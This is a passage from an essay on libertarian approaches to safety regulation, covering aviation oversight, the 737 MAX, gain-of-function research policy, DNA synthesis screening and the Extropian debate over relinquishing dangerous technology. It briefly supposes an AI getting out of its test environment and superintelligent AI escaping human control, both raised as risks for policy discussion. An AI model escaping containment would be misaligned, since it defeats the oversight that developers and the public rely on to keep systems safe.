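The first regulations, the US Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927), opened with the licensing of aircraft. Their basic approach survives. A manufacturer must show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that a new design meets the safety standards. The regulator then issues a type certificate. According to the FAA, the first certificate went to a three-seat biplane in March 1927. The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Pilots must pass written exams, flight tests and medical examinations, and qualify separately for each type of large aircraft they fly.

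These checks do little to stop two sound aircraft with competent pilots from hitting each other. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both planes were flying outside the airspace that controllers managed, so each crew was responsible for seeing and avoiding the other. Two more airliners collided with military jets in the spring of 1958. That August Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the FAA and gave it authority over airspace shared by civil and military aircraft. Passengers couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a more careful airline, because the danger came partly from other people's planes.

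A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It publishes the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it can't make rules or punish anyone. It can criticise the FAA freely because it doesn't write the FAA's rules. The law also bars people from using the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions.

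Fear of punishment can stop people from reporting many safety problems. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie 1991) lists 559 reports of near mid-air collisions in 1965 and 2,230 in 1968, when people who reported them began to receive immunity from penalties. Reports fell from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972, after the immunity ended. Some of the extra reports may have been trivial, but the figures suggest that Robin Hanson's proposal to charge AI companies heavily for near misses could discourage reporting.

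### Safety after 1978

For forty years before deregulation, a federal board decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out those controls. The FAA kept its powers, so "safety was never deregulated," as McKenzie wrote. Critics still feared that price competition would make airlines spend less on maintenance and training.

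McKenzie compared the records of the major airlines on domestic routes:

| Average per year | 1955–77 | 1978–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| Fatal accidents | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Passenger deaths | 168.2 | 121.9 |

The risk per flight fell by more than these totals suggest, because people were flying much more. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) cites a calculation that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. But flying had been getting safer for decades. When Rose projected the pre-1978 trend forward, later accident rates stayed close to it, though slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. There is therefore little sign that deregulation either interrupted the improvement or caused it.

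The safety record of the new airlines is harder to interpret. On 19 jet airlines that entered the market after 1978, the risk of death per flight was 1 in 870,000, against 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one accident each. Studies that counted nonfatal accidents as well mostly found the new airlines no worse than established ones.

Small commuter airlines provide evidence in favour of safety regulation. In 1978, while economic regulation of these airlines was disappearing, the FAA tightened its rules on their pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the fall was in deaths from accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which the new rules addressed.

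Cheaper fares also reduced road deaths by drawing some people out of their cars, though estimates of the number vary widely. McKenzie and the economist John Warner estimated that nearly 1,700 deaths a year were prevented. Rose thought this implausibly large, because it implied that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. She added that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of airline passengers who had died in any of the previous ten years. McKenzie's cautious estimate, based on FAA assumptions, was 27 a year.

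Competition can still affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled each airline's accident rate so that, with everything else equal, it was proportional to

e^(–0.969m)

If an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) rises from 5 to 10 per cent, its expected accident rate the following year falls by about 5 per cent, and its expected fatal accident rate falls by more than 15 per cent.

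The usual margin of error around the 5 per cent figure just includes zero. But when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, the effect was larger and clearer, which counts against the explanation that good managers make their airlines both profitable and safe. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines and didn't clearly appear at the largest. Small airlines may find it harder to borrow for maintenance, or have less to lose when near bankruptcy, as in the judgment-proof problem. The FAA may also watch large airlines more closely. Rose couldn't distinguish these explanations with her data. She suggested that the result could help the FAA decide which airlines to inspect most, and didn't treat it as an argument against deregulation.

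### Separating air traffic control from its regulator

McKenzie thought deregulation hadn't gone far enough. He argued that airports still charged too little for landing at busy times and that the FAA took four to seven years to buy a new radar. Robert Poole of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has proposed since 1982 that a private nonprofit corporation should run air traffic control and charge for its services. The FAA would remain the safety regulator.

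In *Fixing FAA's Safety Conflict*, Poole (2026) argues that the FAA can't police itself properly while it employs the controllers. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA set out to revise its rules on pilot fatigue. Poole says it made no similar effort for controllers after a Kentucky crash that investigators attributed partly to a controller's fatigue. He compares the FAA with the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974.

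A more recent accident supports him. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near the airport 85 times in roughly the previous three years. The FAA both regulated and controlled this airspace and had this evidence of danger, but it left the helicopter route in place.

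People who aren't libertarians have supported the same reform. In 1994 the Clinton administration proposed a government-owned corporation to run air traffic control. Robyn (2025), in *President Trump's air traffic control plan won't fix the real problem*, describes air traffic control as a high-tech service business "trapped in a regulatory agency." Poole counts about 100 countries that have separated air traffic control from regulation. A bill modelled on Canada's system passed a House committee in 2016 with the support of the controllers' union and most major airlines, but groups representing private and business flyers opposed it and it went no further.

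The argument over privatizing air traffic control returned in autumn 2026. In October, Ryan (2026) wrote in *ATC Privatization, Again?* that *The Washington Post* had again raised familiar questions about safety, funding and airspace access. On 13 November a fault grounded flights across the country. In *Ground stop shows why air traffic control should be run*, Poole (2026) attributed the fault to an overloaded router. The administration then asked Congress for $50.1 billion for aviation. The Cato Institute replied in *Trump Wants $50 Billion for Aviation, Congress Should Privatize Air Traffic Control* that the FAA had yet to spend $11.5 billion of the $12.5 billion Congress gave it for air traffic control in 2025.

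Poole's corporation would still be a monopoly, since two rival controllers can't safely direct the same planes, so an unhappy airline couldn't switch to another provider. The good safety records of countries such as Canada don't prove that separation made them safer. But Poole makes a reasonable case that moving air traffic control out of the state would make the regulator more independent, because it would be freer to criticise controllers who didn't work for it.

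### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX showed the risk of this arrangement. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in October 2018 a false reading made it push a Lion Air jet's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

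Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what airline pilots needed to know about MCAS. As a result, the airline pilots' manuals didn't describe the system. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator sessions.

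One reading is that the government did too little oversight. The FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing employees, and weeks before the first crash Congress had passed a law encouraging it to delegate more. On this view, the FAA needed more engineers of its own and should have examined critical systems itself. Congress partly agreed, and in 2020 it required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

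The other reading is that industry had captured the regulator. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did. By then the FAA had enough information and legal power to act. Its certificate may also have done harm by reassuring airlines and passengers who might otherwise have asked more questions.

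Some critics of delegation have returned to private certification. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *History has an ANSWER for FAA's 3rd party inspections* cites UL as a precedent for having a nonprofit body help oversee Boeing, and Negroni's *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA* also draws on UL's example. UL worked for insurers, who wanted it to find dangerous planes because they would have to pay for the crashes, whereas the Boeing employees who approved parts of the MAX worked for the company selling it. This difference matters, but insurers continued to cover the MAX after the first crash, so having their own money at stake didn't make them stop the flights.

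The two readings are compatible. Delegation made it easier for Boeing to keep information from the FAA before the first crash, and more staff might have helped then, but not necessarily afterwards, when officials had a frightening estimate and chose to wait. An independent checker would need access to the manufacturer's information and a reason to act on it quickly.

### Why aviation could learn from its crashes

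The worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Regulation and better technology contributed, but markets also work unusually well in aviation, partly because an airline can hardly hide a crash. Rose reports that in the year to September 1989, *The New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets and four about the dangers of cars. Relative to the number of American deaths, jets received well over a thousand times as much front-page coverage.

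Passengers can also avoid an aircraft after a crash. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks, but bookings were nearly back to normal within eight weeks. Airlines' share prices typically fell by only 1 or 2 per cent after a fatal crash. But the DC-10's manufacturer lost about 10 per cent of its market value in the four days after an earlier crash in 1979, and another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded the fleet. Boeing expected the MAX crisis to cost it more than $18 billion, largely because governments had grounded the planes. Even where customers could see the accidents and leave, much of the financial penalty came from regulators.

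The people a virus laboratory endangers aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. But the greatest difference from aviation is how many accidents people can tolerate. McKenzie's averages imply that the major American airlines had about 1,070 accidents between 1955 and 1977, in which nearly 3,900 passengers died. Investigators could study the wreckage and designers could correct the faults, the kind of trial and error that Wildavsky defended. People could not learn this way from a technology whose accidents each killed a million.

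They would have to learn from smaller failures instead. Rose counted about 87 reported hazards and three accidents for every million airline departures in the 1980s, so airlines had nearly 30 warnings for each accident. Laboratories and AI companies have near misses too. But when a technician is infected or an AI gets out of its test environment, the organisation responsible may be the only one that knows, and it can withhold the information from others who might make the same mistake.

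## Biological research: the state as funder, regulator and source of danger

In 1974, a group of American biologists publicised a danger they could have kept secret. People who think scientists can govern themselves still cite the episode. Governments have a more mixed record in biology. They have built biological weapons, funded some of the riskiest civilian experiments, and then had to decide whether those experiments were safe.

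### Scientists restrain themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974, he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

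In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. They ruled out a few experiments.

This was private governance without a state licence, under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers were few, most of them knew one another, and a short pause did little harm to their work. Many also depended on the same funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Senator Edward Kennedy objected that they were making public policy in private. A rights-based libertarian could make a similar complaint, because the people who might have been infected by an escaped organism had no say.

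In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines. Researchers it funded had to follow them or risk losing their grants, while private companies without federal money could choose whether to comply. Congress considered bills that would have bound everyone but passed none. After a public row over a new laboratory at Harvard, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months, and in 1977 it made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Many biotechnology companies later settled there anyway.

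The feared accidents didn't happen, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, so the guidelines are an exception to the ratchet effect. But because the danger turned out to be small, Asilomar doesn't show that scientists would hold back for long from experiments that were both very dangerous and very profitable.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

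In April 1979, a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson began mapping the cases. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the plant. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores.

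None of the remedies that libertarians rely on was available. The victims couldn't sue the army, newspapers couldn't investigate it, and the secret police took away the hospital records. The treaty had no inspectors. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, but the Soviet programme also worked on smallpox and plague, and the death toll could have been far higher if the plant had released a contagious disease like these.

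Elected governments can create such dangers too. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before the evidence could be tested in court. By comparison, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but the strain it had grown was harmless.

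So far, state programmes have been more capable of causing a biological catastrophe than private groups, mainly because the work takes money and skill. Private groups will become more dangerous if the tools get cheaper or AI supplies the skill. Sverdlovsk is a better argument against secret state laboratories than against state rules for laboratories, because the plant's neighbours would have been safer if someone independent of the army had been able to inspect it.

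### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or improves an existing one. Much of it is harmless, such as altering yeast to make a drug. The dispute is about experiments that help a pathogen spread or make it deadlier. Zdan explains in *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* that these changes make a pathogen easier to study but more dangerous to the public if it escapes.

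In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, revealed that they had made forms of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in the wild, but critics said they had created the virus everyone feared.

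One of those critics, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, says in *Headwinds and harm* that scientists have a duty to study dangerous natural viruses. When a hantavirus spread on a cruise ship, for example, earlier research helped them reassure the public. But he asks defenders of the more dangerous kind of gain-of-function work to name one case in which it helped develop a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine. He was answering W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who had called knowledge from gain-of-function research essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. His challenge is fair, but it leaves out the benefit Fouchier and Kawaoka hoped for, an early warning.

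In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to pause as well. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review system. A committee of officials would now advise on whether to fund research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

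The committee saw only the proposals that the funding agencies sent it, and they sent very few. NIH judged that a grant supporting experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared, fell outside the definition, so it did not refer the grant to the committee. NIH has said that the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have become it. Whether or not NIH applied the definition correctly, it had decided whether anyone else would review research that it wanted to fund.

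The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days. Meanwhile, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and end funding for it in countries such as China. NIH gave institutions until 30 June to review all their federally funded projects (Elliott, 2025).

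The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit, resistant to treatment or able to infect a new species. Agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. If research only has the potential to produce one, an independent review body must first check that it doesn't fall under the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

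The same experiment could therefore be illegal to fund or only need a review, depending on a probability that nobody can measure. Adapting a virus to mice, a routine step in testing vaccines, changes which species it can infect, so someone has to judge how much harm it might do. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation thought the wording too vague. Specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the reviews of doubtful cases because no list could cover everything biologists might do.

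### Why a libertarian senator wants a new agency

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky usually wants fewer federal agencies, but since 2024 he has been trying to create one, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. In March 2025 he and a Democrat, Gary Peters, introduced the current version of his bill, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). The board would have a budget of up to $30 million a year. The president would appoint its nine members: five scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join.

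No federal agency could fund high-risk research unless a majority of the board approved. The bill defines such research as experiments that may make certain pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease, and other work on them that someone could easily misuse. The pathogens include bird flu, SARS-like coronaviruses, smallpox, Ebola and plague. The board would have 120 days to weigh the risks against the benefits and consider whether a safer method could produce the same benefits. It could also set safety requirements for the laboratory and suspend existing grants.

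Applicants would have to declare, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk. Agencies would have to tell the board about every life sciences grant at least 30 days before awarding it, so NIH could no longer decide by itself what the reviewers saw. In an emergency, an agency could fund a project temporarily if the board hadn't answered within 15 days.

The board would control only federal money. A company, a charity or a foreign government could still pay for an experiment that the board refused to fund.

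This limit helps explain why a libertarian can support the bill. A scientist has no right to other people's taxes, so refusing a grant coerces nobody, whereas forbidding a private experiment would require the kind of argument about risk and rights that divided Nozick and Rothbard. The bill also separates paying for research from judging its safety. Congress did something similar when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and Robert Poole wants a similar separation for air traffic control. Senator Rand Paul's office, in *Dr. Rand Paul Reintroduces Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act*, presents the board as a way to hold officials accountable for failures that the pandemic revealed. Redfield and Moffit (2026), in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, likewise want an independent body, rather than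 NIH, to have the final say on these grants.

A stricter libertarian might ask why the government should fund such research at all. The July 2026 policy already bans funding for the most dangerous experiments without a new board. But a future president could withdraw that policy much more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

In *A Risky Review of Research*, Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) judged that the flaws in an earlier version of the bill outweighed its improvements. They had warned that the original would slow the life sciences down. Public choice theory gives some support to that worry. The board would have reason to be too cautious, because everyone would blame it for approving an experiment that started an outbreak, while nobody could identify the people who died because it refused one that would have led to a vaccine. The board could also add pathogens and kinds of research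 to its own remit by majority vote, and it would have the final say on what the definitions meant. Milton Friedman would have counted that discretion heavily against the board.

The case for the board depends much more on how much good research it would stop than on what it would cost to run. Suppose a pandemic costs $10 trillion. A board that costs $30 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a pandemic by 3 in a million. If it also prevented research worth $1 billion a year, it would have to reduce that chance by about 1 in 10,000.

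Its supporters have sometimes claimed too much. When Paul announced the first version, The Blaze's *Sen. Rand Paul proposes legislation to create security board* included a claim that such a law could have prevented the Covid pandemic had it existed ten years earlier. That would be true only if the virus came from a laboratory, American money paid for the work that produced it, and the board would have refused that money. Nobody has established even the first of these. In July 2026, Anthony Fauci, the former head of the NIH institute that funds much of this research, appeared before the Senate committee Paul chairs. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to answer dozens of questions about his handling of the pandemic. Paul's case for the board doesn't depend on what Fauci did, because a funder has a conflict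 of interest even if its staff are all honest.

The committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2, according to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*. It sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment in September 2025. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

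### What the pandemic divided

On 1 January 2020, before most people had heard of the new virus, the economist Tyler Cowen described what he called "state capacity libertarianism" in a blog post. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do. Cowen thought the libertarian movement had largely hollowed out, partly because it had no good answer to problems such as climate change. He still wanted powerful markets and often less regulation, but he argued that markets need a strong state to protect and extend them, and that a strong state need not be large or tyrannical. His version of libertarianism favored public infrastructure, science subsidies and nuclear power more than the usual kind did. He admitted that a rapid increase in state capacity could be dangerous.

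The first weeks of the pandemic seemed to prove him right twice over, because the American government failed at a task it had taken on and also stopped others from doing it. In February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent American laboratories a test that often didn't work. Other laboratories had developed their own tests, but under emergency rules they needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration to use them, and the agency didn't relax this requirement until the end of the month. South Korea had authorised a private company's test in early February.

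Nearly all libertarians could agree that the government should have allowed the tests, but they disagreed about lockdowns. An infectious person who walks into a crowded shop endangers others, which is enough under Mill's harm principle to justify some restraint. But a lockdown confines everyone, so if 1 person in 200 is infectious, it confines 199 harmless people for each dangerous one. Under Rothbard's standard, merely possibly carrying a virus is not an overt act.

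Testing could have narrowed the disagreement. Suppose one person in 200 is infectious, and a test finds every infectious person but gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of the rest. Confining everyone would confine 199 harmless people for each infectious one, while isolating only those who tested positive would confine about two. By holding back tests, the government made it more likely that it would have to choose between coercing everyone and letting the virus spread.

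In October 2020, three scientists met at AIER, the free-market institute, and wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed lockdowns. They proposed letting people at low risk live normally and build up immunity while society protected the old and the sick. Many libertarians welcomed it, but Cowen attacked it in a Bloomberg column. The main practical objection was that low-risk people live with, work with and care for vulnerable people, so the danger would spread beyond those who accepted it. Vaccines also arrived two months later, which made delaying infections more valuable. But lockdowns kept children out of school and closed some businesses permanently, and supporters of lockdowns often gave these harms too little weight.

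Some libertarians accepted a different kind of coercion. In "A Libertarian Case for Mandatory Vaccination" (2018), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that people may be forced to stop taking part in a collective activity that imposes an unjust risk, even if each person's contribution is tiny. His argument would also cover the 10,000 operators whose small permitted risks add up. Many other libertarians rejected vaccine mandates as a violation of self-ownership.

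Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, became director of NIH and in 2026 announced the ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The two positions are compatible because he was limiting state action in both cases, first by opposing the use of force against people who might be infected and later by ending government funding for experiments that might make a virus more dangerous.

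### Private laboratories and synthetic DNA

Like the 1976 guidelines, the July 2026 policy depends on federal funding for its force. Institutions that take federal money must also report any dangerous research they do with private money. The policy only "strongly" encourages other laboratories to follow similar procedures, and warns that those that don't might find it harder to get federal funding later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Trump's 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, but by July 2026 the government had only assigned the question to a working group.

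This is a problem for a libertarian who wants the state to spend less on science. If the government pays for 80 per cent of risky research, the conditions on its grants apply to at least 80 per cent of it. If the government cuts its share to 40 per cent and private funders replace the money, the same experiments continue with less oversight.

The molecular biologist Alina Chan has called for an independent regulator with powers over private work as well. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* summarises her argument. She counted at least 53 laboratories at the highest safety level in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999, and cited a review that found about 300 cases of laboratory workers catching the pathogens they were studying between 2000 and 2021. Most such infections don't spread to anyone else, and an increase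 in secure laboratories isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. Her regulator could forbid an experiment, not just refuse to fund it, so it would need a justification that Paul's board doesn't.

A narrower approach is to control the materials. Companies make DNA to order from a customer's sequence, so someone could build a virus without having a sample of it. In 2017, Canadian researchers revealed that they had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they had bought by mail for about $100,000. An American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine had paid for the work. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

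Nucleic acid screening began as private governance. Leading suppliers formed a consortium that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, applies a common protocol for checking orders and customers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research grants. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. Trump's 2025 order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the replacement did not appear until 5 November 2026.

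The new policy is stricter, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. From October 2027, suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with software that a federal agency has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

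Private buyers can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Even if 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the twentieth. Screening also costs money, so a supplier that screens may lose business to one that doesn't. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for it.

In June 2026, an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Its co-organisers included scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank on the American right. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Nobel laureates, and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* notes that many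 of the largest suppliers already screen their orders. Two bills in Congress would require all suppliers to do so. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, which would have the Commerce Department write the rules.

Suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that forced their cheaper rivals to do the same, as Yandle's theory predicts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture among the risks of the new rules. But those rivals can charge less partly because they leave strangers to bear a risk, so a libertarian who objects to pollution has less reason to defend this kind of competition.

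Mandatory screening closely resembles Mill's register of poison sales. It would leave people free to buy DNA for honest purposes and would require far less surveillance than monitoring every laboratory. It also improves on the register, which mostly helped the police after a murder, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order before anyone uses the DNA. Its weakest point is foreign supply. Hopkins expects foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their American customers, but a supplier with no American customers would not have that reason.

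## Why some libertarians make an exception for artificial intelligence

A law requiring every supplier to screen DNA orders would be a modest exception to the libertarian preference for leaving peaceful people alone. Some libertarians want a much larger exception for artificial intelligence. They want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on building the most capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of such a ban, came out of a Californian movement that expected free markets and new technology to solve nearly every human problem.

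### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More, who later proposed the Proactionary Principle, and Tom Bell, a fellow graduate student in Los Angeles, printed 50 copies of a journal called *Extropy*. Bell had coined the word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, the Extropians hoped to cure ageing, settle space and copy human minds into computers. Some arranged to have their bodies frozen if they died before ageing was cured.

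The Extropians thought governments could only get in the way. One of their founding principles was "spontaneous order," Hayek's term for useful patterns, such as market prices, that arise from many people's separate choices without anyone designing them. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) told his readers that their technologies would change society enormously, so they had to consider what should constrain them. He proposed respect for spontaneous order, which mainly constrained anyone who wanted to plan the future for other people. The Observer (1995) listed an end to "the evils of big government and cellulite" among the movement's hopes and noted the influence of Hayek and Ayn Rand.

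Some members had tried to apply Hayek's ideas. The engineer Eric Drexler and the programmer Mark Miller proposed networks in which computers would sell their spare processing time to the highest bidder, with no central operator. Their friend Phil Salin started a private rocket company and found that the taxpayer-funded space shuttle was undercutting it.

In the 1990s the extropian movement ran an email list. Max More recalled in a comment on Roots of Progress that Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took part, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Robin Hanson among the notable members. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* credits the group with influencing much of today's rationalist movement, which grew up around LessWrong. Members didn't necessarily share the list's politics, but regular readers would have encountered Hayek's case against planning long before anyone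 proposed a moratorium on AI.

### The nanotechnology debate

Drexler was best known for writing about nanotechnology, building things atom by atom. He imagined machines the size of bacteria that could clear arteries or work together to assemble a rocket engine. But if such machines could copy themselves, they might turn everything else in the world into more copies, a danger that became known as "grey goo."

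Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for the "relinquishment" of some of this research in an essay for Wired (2000). He wanted to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He was also worried about genetic engineering and intelligent robots. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against, and that ideas were harder to contain than uranium because people could copy them freely.

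Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, and he said the 1972 convention had built on it. The example was unfortunate because the Soviet Union had secretly violated the convention. He admitted that governments would have to check compliance on an unprecedented scale, and that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

More replied in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical and military benefits, and that forcing them to do so would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia." He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the malicious. He also objected to delay because people were already dying every day from ageing and diseases that these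 technologies might cure. He called these deaths the "serial extinction of humanity."

More accepted that superintelligent AI might escape human control and said people should keep working on the problem, though he hoped they would merge with intelligent machines instead of trying to block them. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. A libertarian can respect that as a decision about More's own life, but if the technology endangers everyone, he is also deciding for other people, which is much harder to defend.

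Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the board of Drexler's Foresight Institute, wanted some regulation but not a ban. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), he argued that officials couldn't define what to prohibit. A narrow definition would miss most of the relevant research, while a broad one would cover computer chips and much of biotechnology. Officials would also struggle to find research that needed only computers and microscopes, some of them homemade, and honest scientists would spend their time applying for permits. Finally, the ban would have to be perfect, because if it stopped 99.999 per cent of the research but missed a few projects run by rogue states, those states would have a monopoly.

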